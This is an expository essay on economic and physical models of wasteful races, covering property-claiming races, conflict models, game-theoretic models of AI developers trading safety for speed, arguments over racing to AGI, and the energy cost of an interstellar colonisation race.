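Lueck and Miceli derive the same result in *Property Law* for any asset that grows steadily in value and costs a fixed amount to claim. An owner with no rivals waits until the income from the asset covers the interest on that cost. Identical rivals claim it as soon as its total value covers the cost, which leaves them with no profit. With 5% interest and income that grows by 3% a year, they claim it about 30 years too early, whatever the claim costs. In a fast takeoff, such rivals might build space industry long before it was worth building.

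Competitors waste less when they are unequally matched. If one claimant can take possession using fewer resources than the rest, it needs to move only just before its nearest rival would, so it keeps the value of its advantage. If all the claimants know how much each would have to use, the others may not race at all, and the most efficient claimant can wait for the best moment. Waste also falls in Dai's game if one player has to burn nine times as much as the other for the same effect. Each then burns 0.09 of a galaxy instead of 0.25, so the total loss falls from 25% to 9%, but the stronger player takes 90% of the second galaxy.

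Lueck and Miceli warn that such an advantage may not last, because rivals can invest in the same methods and become equal again. If catching up were easy, competitors would again burn the prize's whole value, but Lueck and Miceli doubt that it usually is, since talent and luck are hard to buy. Scholars also disagree about how much value real races have destroyed. In *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), Anderson and Hill criticised American homesteading, in which settlers could claim free farms, for causing wasteful races. Another economist, Douglas Allen, argued that the waste was small.

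How much competitors waste also depends on what they can claim. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes a claim to a whole stock from a claim to what someone takes from it. Hunters on the American plains owned the bison they killed, but nobody owned the herd, so each had a reason to kill more before others did. Similarly, a settler who owned a whole star could use it slowly, but settlers who owned only the energy they had collected would have a reason to collect it as fast as they could, even where this wasted most of it.

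Haddock's preferred remedy for the race to claim land is an auction. A government claims the land first and sells it when it becomes worth using. Buyers bid away the expected profit, so nobody gains by arriving early, and the money that settlers would have wasted on the race goes to the government. An auction is more promising for outsiders than a bargain among the racers, since a government could share the proceeds with people who owned nothing. But Haddock warns that if claiming land makes governments richer, they will compete to claim it, which he calls a common pool "on a grander scale". He thinks "mightiest possession" still decides such contests.

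### When nobody's property is safe

Dai's players can safely keep whatever they do not burn. In a model by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, nothing that either side produces is safe. Each side divides its resources between weapons and useful production, and the two sides then fight over everything they have produced. Tullock's formula determines the outcome.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two equally strong and productive sides each put a fraction *r*/(*r* + 1) of their resources into weapons, however rich they are. When *r* is 1, this is half. The two players who had won 500 galaxies each after burning only one would now spend 500 of their combined 1,000 galaxies on arms. This changes the answer a great deal, because the waste grows in proportion to everything the players own, even when there is nothing new to win.

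Adding players leaves each one with less, both in a race for a fixed prize and in Hirshleifer's model. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares the two. When *r* is 1, what each player has left is inversely proportional to the square of the number of players in the race, but only to the number of players in Hirshleifer's model, where newcomers bring resources of their own. Even so, ten equal players in Hirshleifer's model put 90% of their resources into weapons.

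The poorer side can do surprisingly well. If one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, and *r* is 1, each spends 25 on weapons. They produce 50 units with the rest and get 25 each, so the richer side loses 35 and the poorer side loses 15. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It happens because the poorer side gains more by seizing goods than by making them. The same incentive favours a side that is bad at production. If one side is four times as productive as the other, the less productive one buys twice as many weapons and wins two-thirds of the time. This gives an advantage to anyone with no better use for their resources than fighting. Carlsmith feared that locust-like values would have such an advantage, but here the winners need not enjoy fighting.

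Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the two sides could agree to divide the goods without fighting and still buy weapons, because a well-armed side can demand better terms. A settlement prevents destruction, but it ends the waste on arms only if each side can trust the other to disarm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the losses tend to grow over longer periods, since both sides invest in taking things instead of in new ideas.

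In Hirshleifer's basic model, each weapon is as effective for attackers as for defenders. If conflict in space is defence-dominant, as Greenblatt expects, owners could protect their stars with few resources, and the share wasted would be much less than half. According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), a lawless balance lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive.

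## Models of AI developers who trade safety for speed

Competitors usually give up some of their own money or galaxies to improve their chance of winning. AI developers can also sacrifice safety, for example by skipping tests to save time, and everyone suffers if this leads to a catastrophe. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013, mainly to find out how much risk of catastrophe rational developers would accept.

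### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not care whose AI works, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

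Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The extra danger matters only if this team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

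The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, defines competitive pressure as the rate at which investment raises a team's chance of winning. In this model a team invests by giving up safety, and the rate is 1/μ. If capability varies widely between teams, giving up some safety rarely changes who wins, so the pressure is low.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives that chance when μ is 2, which means capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety.

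| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. More knowledge about capabilities raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add risk as well, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is seldom weak.

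### Luck, laggards and pacts

In Armstrong's model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's AI can do harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both assumptions in a two-player model. In that model, races where a lead is more decisive are more dangerous, or at least no safer, for most values of the other parameters. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only when a lead is highly decisive. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. When luck matters more, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge is often safer. Armstrong's warning about information therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory.

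If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous. Losers tend to be weaker developers who have taken fewer safety precautions, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it holds back. A bitter enemy that is only somewhat behind will gamble because it can't win safely, and the leader may take more risks in turn. Such a race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, but a race with moderate enmity or a weak laggard becomes more dangerous.

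This matters for pacts in which a leader shares technical knowledge and the laggard promises restraint. Sharing knowledge with a capable, hostile rival might make the leader safer even if the rival's promise were unreliable. But sharing it with a weaker or less hostile rival could start a race that would not otherwise have happened, so the leader would need a way to check that the laggard kept its promise.

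Better safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a weak system with a 3% risk of disaster because the powerful one has a 20% risk. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 8%, the state might switch to it, raising the overall risk from 3% to 8%. Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

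### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited budgets racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. Being first is extremely valuable, but doom harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

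When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, some of it moves from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Firms can expect to gain from AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A stripped-down race with invented numbers has all these features. Each of *n* firms spends a fraction *a* of its budget on speed. A firm's chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it wins, the probability of doom equals its *a*. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and doom costs every firm 1. If one firm spends *x* on speed while each of the others spends *a*, its expected payoff is

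*k*[*x*(1 − 2*x*) − (*n* − 1)*a*²] / (1 + *k*[*x* + (*n* − 1)*a*])

Here *k* is the size of the budget. The term 1 − 2*x* is what the firm gets on average when it wins, the term with *a*² is the harm it expects from its rivals, and the bottom line discounts payoffs that come later. Choosing the best *x*, then setting it equal to *a* because the firms are identical, gives

(1 − 4*a*) + *ka*[(*n* − 1) − (3*n* − 1)*a*] = 0

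With a discount rate of 10% a year, a firm moving at full speed would take on average ten years to reach AGI if *k* = 1, and one year if *k* = 10.

| Firms | Risk of doom, small budgets (*k* = 1) | Risk of doom, large budgets (*k* = 10) | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −0.24 |

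With ten well-funded firms, everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm gains by quitting. Allowing for the delay before AGI arrives, a firm that races expects a payoff of −0.23 and a firm that quits expects −0.30, because the other nine carry on and may doom it anyway. Dziuda likewise told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms caught in such a race "may as well participate" and hope to win.

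The critical size is three here only because the model sets the harm from doom equal to the benefit of victory. If the harm were a quarter as large, the critical size would be six. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a regulator cannot use the model to determine how many developers are too many.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when the market is smaller than the critical size and raises it when the market is larger. In a small market, firms want AGI and rush because they are impatient. A larger budget shortens the wait, so they can put more effort into safety. In a crowded market, AGI is bad for the average firm, so firms want to delay it, but they have less reason to hold back when budgets are large because one firm's restraint then hardly delays AGI.

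The argument that wasteful competition speeds a race to the bottom by using up slack works best for a race between a few developers who still expect to profit from AGI. In one example, two firms that lose 90% of their budgets become more reckless, raising the risk of doom from 21% to 24%, whereas ten firms with the same loss become slightly less reckless.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower. In the two-firm example with large budgets, each firm spends 21% on speed and has an expected payoff of 0.146. If one firm could bind itself to 17%, the other's best reply would be about 20%, and their expected payoffs would rise to 0.152 and 0.194 respectively. Because the rival gains much more, each firm would rather the other made the commitment. A promise alone would not work, since a firm that could secretly return to a higher speed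 would do so. This gives firms a selfish reason to support rules that bind the whole industry.

### Why extra rivals can help

A year earlier, Mattias Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different result about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own AI. Looser limits make the AI stronger, but the loosest limit anyone chooses determines the risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete under Tullock's formula. Each player receives π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

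A player whose limits are tighter than a rival's gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens them. All the players end up equally reckless, and the one that values victory most sets the level. If the risk rises in a straight line as the limits loosen, its lowest stable level is

1 / [1 + *n*²(1 + π/*n*) / ((*n* − 1)*r*π)]

where *r* is decisiveness and π is the value of winning to the most eager player.

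Suppose winning is worth 0.1, a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With *r* at 3, two players accept about a 7% risk of catastrophe and ten players accept less than 3%. With *r* at 30, the figures are 42% and 21%. Two equal rivals then each expect a payoff of −0.02 when *r* is 3 and −0.39 when *r* is 30, though each could have had close to 0.05 if both had been careful. These are the best stable outcomes. A worse one, in which everyone drops all restrictions, is always stable too.

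Adding firms makes the race more dangerous in the 2026 model but safer in the 2025 one. In Armstrong's model and in the stripped-down AGI race, a firm that cuts corners adds danger only if it wins. More rivals make it less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to harm it. In the 2025 model, a player that loosens its limits beyond everyone else's endangers itself whether or not it wins. More rivals leave that danger nearly unchanged, but they make a small gain in strength less likely to decide the contest. Dafoe's slope falls from *r*/4 to 9*r*/100 per proportional increase in strength when the number of equal players rises from two to ten.

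So whether merging AI companies would improve safety depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the first finished system, having fewer developers is safer. If any developer's system could cause a catastrophe during the race, going from two developers to three may reduce the risk, though having only one would be safest in both models.

### Does a more destructive race go faster?

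Besides lost slack, there is a stronger reason to expect negative-sum competition to speed up races to the bottom. A catastrophe also harms those who abstain, so abstaining adds little to their safety, and waiting lets a rival move first. Tan (2025) formalizes this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *q* the probability that the AI is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* each player's loss from a catastrophe, and *S* the follower's share of the prize.

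- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*q*], however large that loss is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is safe 80% of the time, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and the winner takes everything. Each player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the region would extend from 12.5 to 262.5.

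The lower limit stays the same, however. In this version, a worse catastrophe neither slows the race nor makes anyone deploy earlier, but it does make the same decision more destructive.

Tan finds that players race faster when they distrust the safety of each other's AI. Suppose each thinks its own AI is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, though at least one of them must be wrong. Going first then seems to each player to reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so each would rush to deploy even an AI that had no other value. This motive grows stronger as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

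Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race. With the original numbers, the suicide region disappears if the follower is guaranteed 40% of the prize. Tan suggests windfall clauses, which commit a company to give away part of enormous profits. In this model the money must reach the rival, because a clause that paid only the general public would make winning less attractive but leave the loser no better off.

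*D* cancels because Tan assumes that if a player waits, its rival will deploy at once and at the same level of risk. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, and *D* no longer cancels. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in a model where neither side has started racing, if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any moment.

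If the risk per year is the same however far beyond the safe level the leader goes, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing once that risk exceeds

(1 − *g*) × (growth in profits when both race)

When the risk is low, the stable outcome is for both firms to race. In a middle range, racing and pacing (developing AI no faster than safety research allows) are both stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but steady racing is not. A firm that stopped pacing could not count on keeping its lead, because the other would race to catch up. If racing would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at three-quarters of top speed, a yearly risk of 5% is enough to make pacing stable.

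These firms care only about their own profits, so the result does not require any concern for the public. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can develop a more capable system in secret before deploying it, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The cutoffs depend on the assumption that profits grow exponentially with capability, which makes the firms' choices look the same at every level of technology.

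A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as permanent. In its model, a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends, because neither wants to continue alone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become stable, and disaster is then certain. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, so a modest improvement can make an early stop harder to achieve.

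So competition doesn't always make developers race faster. The risk of a shared catastrophe encourages restraint when developers can see and respond to each other's restraint. It doesn't when a rival will deploy regardless, and it speeds up the race when each developer believes that only it can be trusted. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even delay deployment, because firms sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

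A wide gap between rivals also often weakens the incentive to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that can each race or pause, and assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. A state with a clear lead may pause because it can probably win without hurrying, but the laggard may then race to take advantage of the pause. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind likewise chose the unsafe option more often. Roussel and his colleagues chose the 15% figure and the curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning, so their model's thresholds between outcomes are only illustrative.

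Dafoe extends the worry about safety to any value that developers could trade for performance, such as privacy or equality. A developer that cuts corners on safety may die with everyone else, but one that stops sharing its gains with the public loses nothing and has more to spend on the race. A high risk of catastrophe could therefore persuade two rivals to slow down without making them any more willing to share.

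### The case against racing, and the reply

Several of these models suggest that a government should try to avoid a race, but they leave open what it should do if a rival might race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They then revise the payoffs, which serve only to rank the outcomes, in two steps.

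| A state's payoff | Neither races | Only this state races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the extra dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The extra dangers of racing include loss of control over AI and war to stop a rival from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals could steal the trained model or sabotage the data centres that run it. Very rapid progress might produce a larger lead, but would also make it more likely that no human controlled the AI.

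Their final numbers don't quite support their conclusion. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better. That would change if holding back were strictly better when the rival also holds back. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. It would also change if a two-sided race were worse than letting the rival win, which it might be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction could be worse than domination by a rival but leave this out of their numbers. Including it could turn the situation into one like Dai's button game, where the more cautious player gives way.

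The strongest reply is that the rival will race regardless, so a state that holds back still bears most of the danger and also loses the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thought any such deal would be unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too rewarding.

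Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no state can be certain of that, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. This is a good answer to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it doesn't address breakout. If one side could win within months of secretly breaking a treaty, good intentions at signing would offer little protection. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether inspectors could detect the breach in time.

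Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though many Americans already speak of a race. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by trying to beat it.

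## What physics says about how much a race into space would burn

If the racers avoid a catastrophe on Earth, they can then compete for the rest of the cosmic endowment. They will burn most of it only if burning more resources keeps letting them claim more. Whether it does depends on how fast a spacecraft can go, how far it can travel without stopping, and how quickly its owners can turn a star into fuel.

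### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's 1998 model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a small spacecraft that can build a whole economy from local materials. It lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches seeds of its own. No one can enforce property rights, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first. Each colony chooses how long to grow, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and tough to make them.

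Let *R* be the resources that a colony has when it launches, *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The colony can afford *R*/*C* seeds, so the number of new colonies it founds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Suppose a colony has enough resources to build 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, so it founds 100 colonies. Its neighbour builds faster seeds that each take ten times the resources, so it founds only ten, but those ten are further out, where the best oases are still empty. Their descendants can make the same trade again. The process stops when *G*, the average number of seeds that survive from each leading colony, falls to 1, however rich the colonies are. If *G* were higher, some colony could still pull ahead by building fewer, faster seeds, and if it were lower, the colonists at the front would die out.

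Making seeds tougher can also use up a great deal of wealth. If the danger per light-year is constant, making seeds twice as tough reduces *A* to its square root. A colony that needed to launch a trillion ordinary seeds would then need only a million, so it would be willing to spend a million times as many resources on each.

Nobody in the model has to want this. Selection is enough, because colonists with other priorities fall behind.

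Hanson never estimates what fraction of all resources the settlers burn. His model counts only the resources that a colony can quickly turn into more seeds. This fits his explanation for why stars look unused. Astronomers had checked 230 nearby stars like the Sun and found nothing that blocked even 1% of any star's light. Hanson suggested that collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might take too long for settlers in a hurry. Starlight and stellar mass make up most of the ordinary matter and energy that settlers could use, so if they leave the stars alone, they burn very little of the total.

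Settlers who used all the light from a star like the Sun for a million years would use only one ten-thousandth of the light it emits over its life of about ten billion years. The star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light, so they would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy in its mass. Hanson's model is therefore compatible with a loss of either less than a millionth or nearly everything.

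The burnt region might not stay empty. According to Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a few colonists who gave up the chase and stayed behind could soon refill the abandoned oases around them. Competition selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, because diverting a tiny share of resources hardly slows the front. Hanson claimed only that the forecast's assumptions had at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. One assumption is that no seed can quickly and reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage, so the fastest way to travel far is to make frequent stops.

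### Fewer stops and better passengers

Selection for haste needs many generations. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so settlers who stop every ten light-years need 10,000 generations to cross it, while settlers who cross it in two hops need two. Sandberg's *Space races* describes earlier work in which a civilization uses a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe then builds others to settle the stars around it. Hardly any selection could take place under that plan.

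In a thought experiment from 2012, a civilization with better aims races a neighbour that starts expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can build the same ships and travel just as fast, carrying instructions to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim.

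A ship that can build an industry from rock already carries an AI and an enormous technical library, so the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about four days behind. The expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before this delay matters. In an endless universe without that limit, even so small a delay would eventually let the Locusts take almost everything.

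The instructions must be copied many times, but computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than genes can. The bigger weakness is that the Eudaimonians must race as hard as the Locusts. If Locusts burn half a galaxy to speed up their next launch, the Eudaimonians have to match them. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that decent values could keep their share of whatever is left, but only a slight reason to expect less burning. Eudaimonian colonies can stop once they have no further targets in reach, since they then have no reason to burn anything for speed.

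### What speed costs

A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *m* is its mass, *v* is its speed, *c* is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 99% of the speed of light (0.99*c*), γ is about 7.1, so the kinetic energy is about 6.1 times the probe's rest energy (*mc*², the energy contained in its mass). At 0.999*c*, it is about 21.4 times the rest energy. Over a million light-years, the faster probe arrives about 9,100 years sooner.

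Stopping is expensive too. Sandberg gives the formula for an ideal rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light. To arrive at rest with one tonne of payload, the probe must set out with a mass of γ(1 + *v*/*c*) tonnes. Accelerating that mass to γ multiplies the bill by another factor of γ, if one counts the mass itself as well as the launch energy. The total simplifies to

payload / (1 − *v*/*c*)

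| Speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of rest energy | Total cost, in multiples of the payload | Years behind a light beam after a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 10 | 111,000 |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 | 10,000 | 100 |

Each extra nine in a ship's speed, such as going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*, takes ten times as much fuel and removes nine-tenths of the remaining delay relative to light. Real engines would need even more fuel. At 0.87*c*, a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 tonnes at launch for each tonne it delivered, compared with 3.7 for an ideal rocket. Travellers might therefore prefer to brake with magnetic sails, which drag against the thin gas between the stars.

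These multiples are large, but they apply to very small payloads. Suppose a group sent one tonne to each of ten billion stars, Sandberg's round number for a galaxy. At 0.999*c* this would take 10¹³ tonnes of mass-energy, which the Sun radiates in about a month. At 0.9999*c* it would take nine months of the Sun's output. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a speed race across one galaxy would use only a tiny fraction of one star's remaining output.

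Materials would also fail before the energy ran out. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a particle beam and heats it. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, or 0.997*c*. A thin rod of the same length, flying end-on, could reach γ = 96 before getting that hot.

Dust also limits how fast probes can travel, especially small ones. In Sandberg's crude test, a probe survives a collision if the energy released is less than the energy that holds its atoms together. A 30-gram probe as strong as diamond would survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain only below about 0.13*c*, while a one-tonne probe of the same strength could pass the test at a Lorentz factor (γ) of nearly 300. The test may be too generous, because the blast would be concentrated in one part of the probe.

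A civilization with no rivals would have little reason to push these limits. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. A delay of 9,100 years would therefore lose about two parts in a million. Travelling more slowly for the whole journey loses more, because the delay grows with distance. Over ten billion light-years, a probe at 0.99*c* falls 91 million years behind one at 0.999*c*, which at Ord's rate would lose nearly 2% of what humanity could reach. A patient planner might spend the extra energy to reach 0.999*c* on the longest journeys, but going from there to 0.9999*c* would save only a tenth as much.

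Rivals have a much stronger motive to go faster, because whoever arrives a day earlier may get the whole star.

### When the richer group gets everything

Suppose two groups start from the same place with 51 and 49 units of mass. Each sends 10 units of probes to the same stars and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The formula in *Space races* sets a group's γ equal to its total mass divided by the mass of its probes, which is 5.1 for the richer group and 4.9 for the poorer one. The richer group's probes reach a star 1,000 light-years away about 1.7 years before the others. They also reach all the other stars first, so the group with 51% of the resources gets all of the stars.

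This is the most decisive kind of contest, in which the slightest lead wins. As economists would expect, both groups burn about 80% of what they started with, and the poorer group loses nearly everything. But if they started with one solar system and were competing for a galaxy of ten billion stars, they burn less than a billionth of the total.

The poorer group can compete by sending fewer, faster probes to a handful of the best targets. This plan depends on secrecy, because the richer group can shift its own resources to match if it finds out. Once both groups' probes travel at the highest speed they can survive, extra energy no longer gets them there earlier. Each launch is then a bet that the rival's probe will fail or run late, and the richer group's main advantage is that it can launch more probes.

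The group that launches first may also lose. In one of Sandberg's examples, one group has 80% of a solar system and sends its probes to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, arriving after 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct launch would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. Sandberg points out that the first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

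Waiting makes even more sense during a fast takeoff, when resources grow quickly. Suppose a group can already launch at 0.99*c* and its resources double every year. By the cost formula above, doubling the resources halves the delay between a beam of light's arrival and the probe's. For a star 1,000 light-years away, that delay is about ten years, so the first year of waiting cuts it by five years, the second by two and a half, and the third by a little over one. A fourth would cut it by less than a year, so the group should leave after three. For a target a million light-years away, the best wait would be 13 years, though even the thin rod would reach its heat limit after seven.

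Hanson reaches a similar result with a different model, in which settlers who want their descendants to stay at the front should not leave home in earnest until growth there slows. He later adds that while Earth's economy is still growing fast, richer and more advanced expeditions could overrun anyone who left early. The crucial time for an agreement is when growth slows and anyone who leaves becomes harder to catch.

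A fast takeoff might therefore leave a few years between when the leaders could first launch and when they would do best to launch. They could use this time to agree on how to divide space. But waiting favours whoever is richest, so a weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

### More ships instead of faster ones

In 2026, Dai and Greenblatt argued over how much a race into space would waste. Greenblatt thought a very small fraction of resources would be enough to launch a huge number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so burning more would gain little. He said he had not looked into it seriously. The figures above support his claim about speed.

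Dai conceded that adding nines eventually stops being worthwhile, but said rivals could instead send more colony ships, with warships to escort them. Dai also doubted that ships could cross the whole reachable universe in one trip. If their practical range were about ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies, settlers would have to advance in stages, and each new colony would have new targets within reach. If colonists could also convert stars into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding them to small black holes that radiate the energy, they might use up whole galaxies to power the next stage.

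The amount burned depends heavily on the number of stages. If the reachable universe is a ball centred on Earth and settlers fill it outward in equal steps, the racers burn almost nothing in the first step, because they start with only one solar system. The colonies in each shell then compete for the next one. In the worst case they burn everything they hold, so only the outermost shell survives. In a milder case, two equal rivals compete for each shell under Tullock's formula with *r* = 1, which suits a race where each ship is like a lottery ticket. Together they burn half the value of the next shell, or everything they have if that is less.

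| Steps to the edge | Loss if every colony burns everything | Loss under Tullock's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 49% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% |

The edge of the reachable universe is about 16 billion light-years away. Settlers who can travel 30 million light-years at a time would need more than 500 steps to get there, so Dai's assumptions do lead to enormous waste.

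But they lead there only if colonists can burn stars quickly. If colonists instead had to live on starlight and launch within 1,000 years of arriving to stay in the race, they would use a ten-millionth of a star's lifetime light before each launch, and they would waste no larger a share over 500 steps than over five. Nobody knows whether a civilization could take a star apart in 1,000 years. This uncertainty affects the answer far more than the energy needed to add another nine to the launch speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed.

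Hazards on the way could force settlers to stop more often. If half of all ships survive a trip of 1,000 light-years and the danger is constant, about one in a thousand survives 10,000 light-years, and only one in 10³⁰ survives 100,000. A few spare ships are therefore enough for shorter trips, but beyond some distance no practical number would be. That distance may be much longer between galaxies, where space is emptier than it is within them, but no spacecraft has tested this.

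Refuelling stops also delay a ship by lengthening its route. A ship at 0.999*c* will arrive later than one flying straight at 0.99*c* if its detours for fuel add more than 0.9% to the distance. This favours long direct flights over a chain of refuelling stops, as long as a direct flight is possible.

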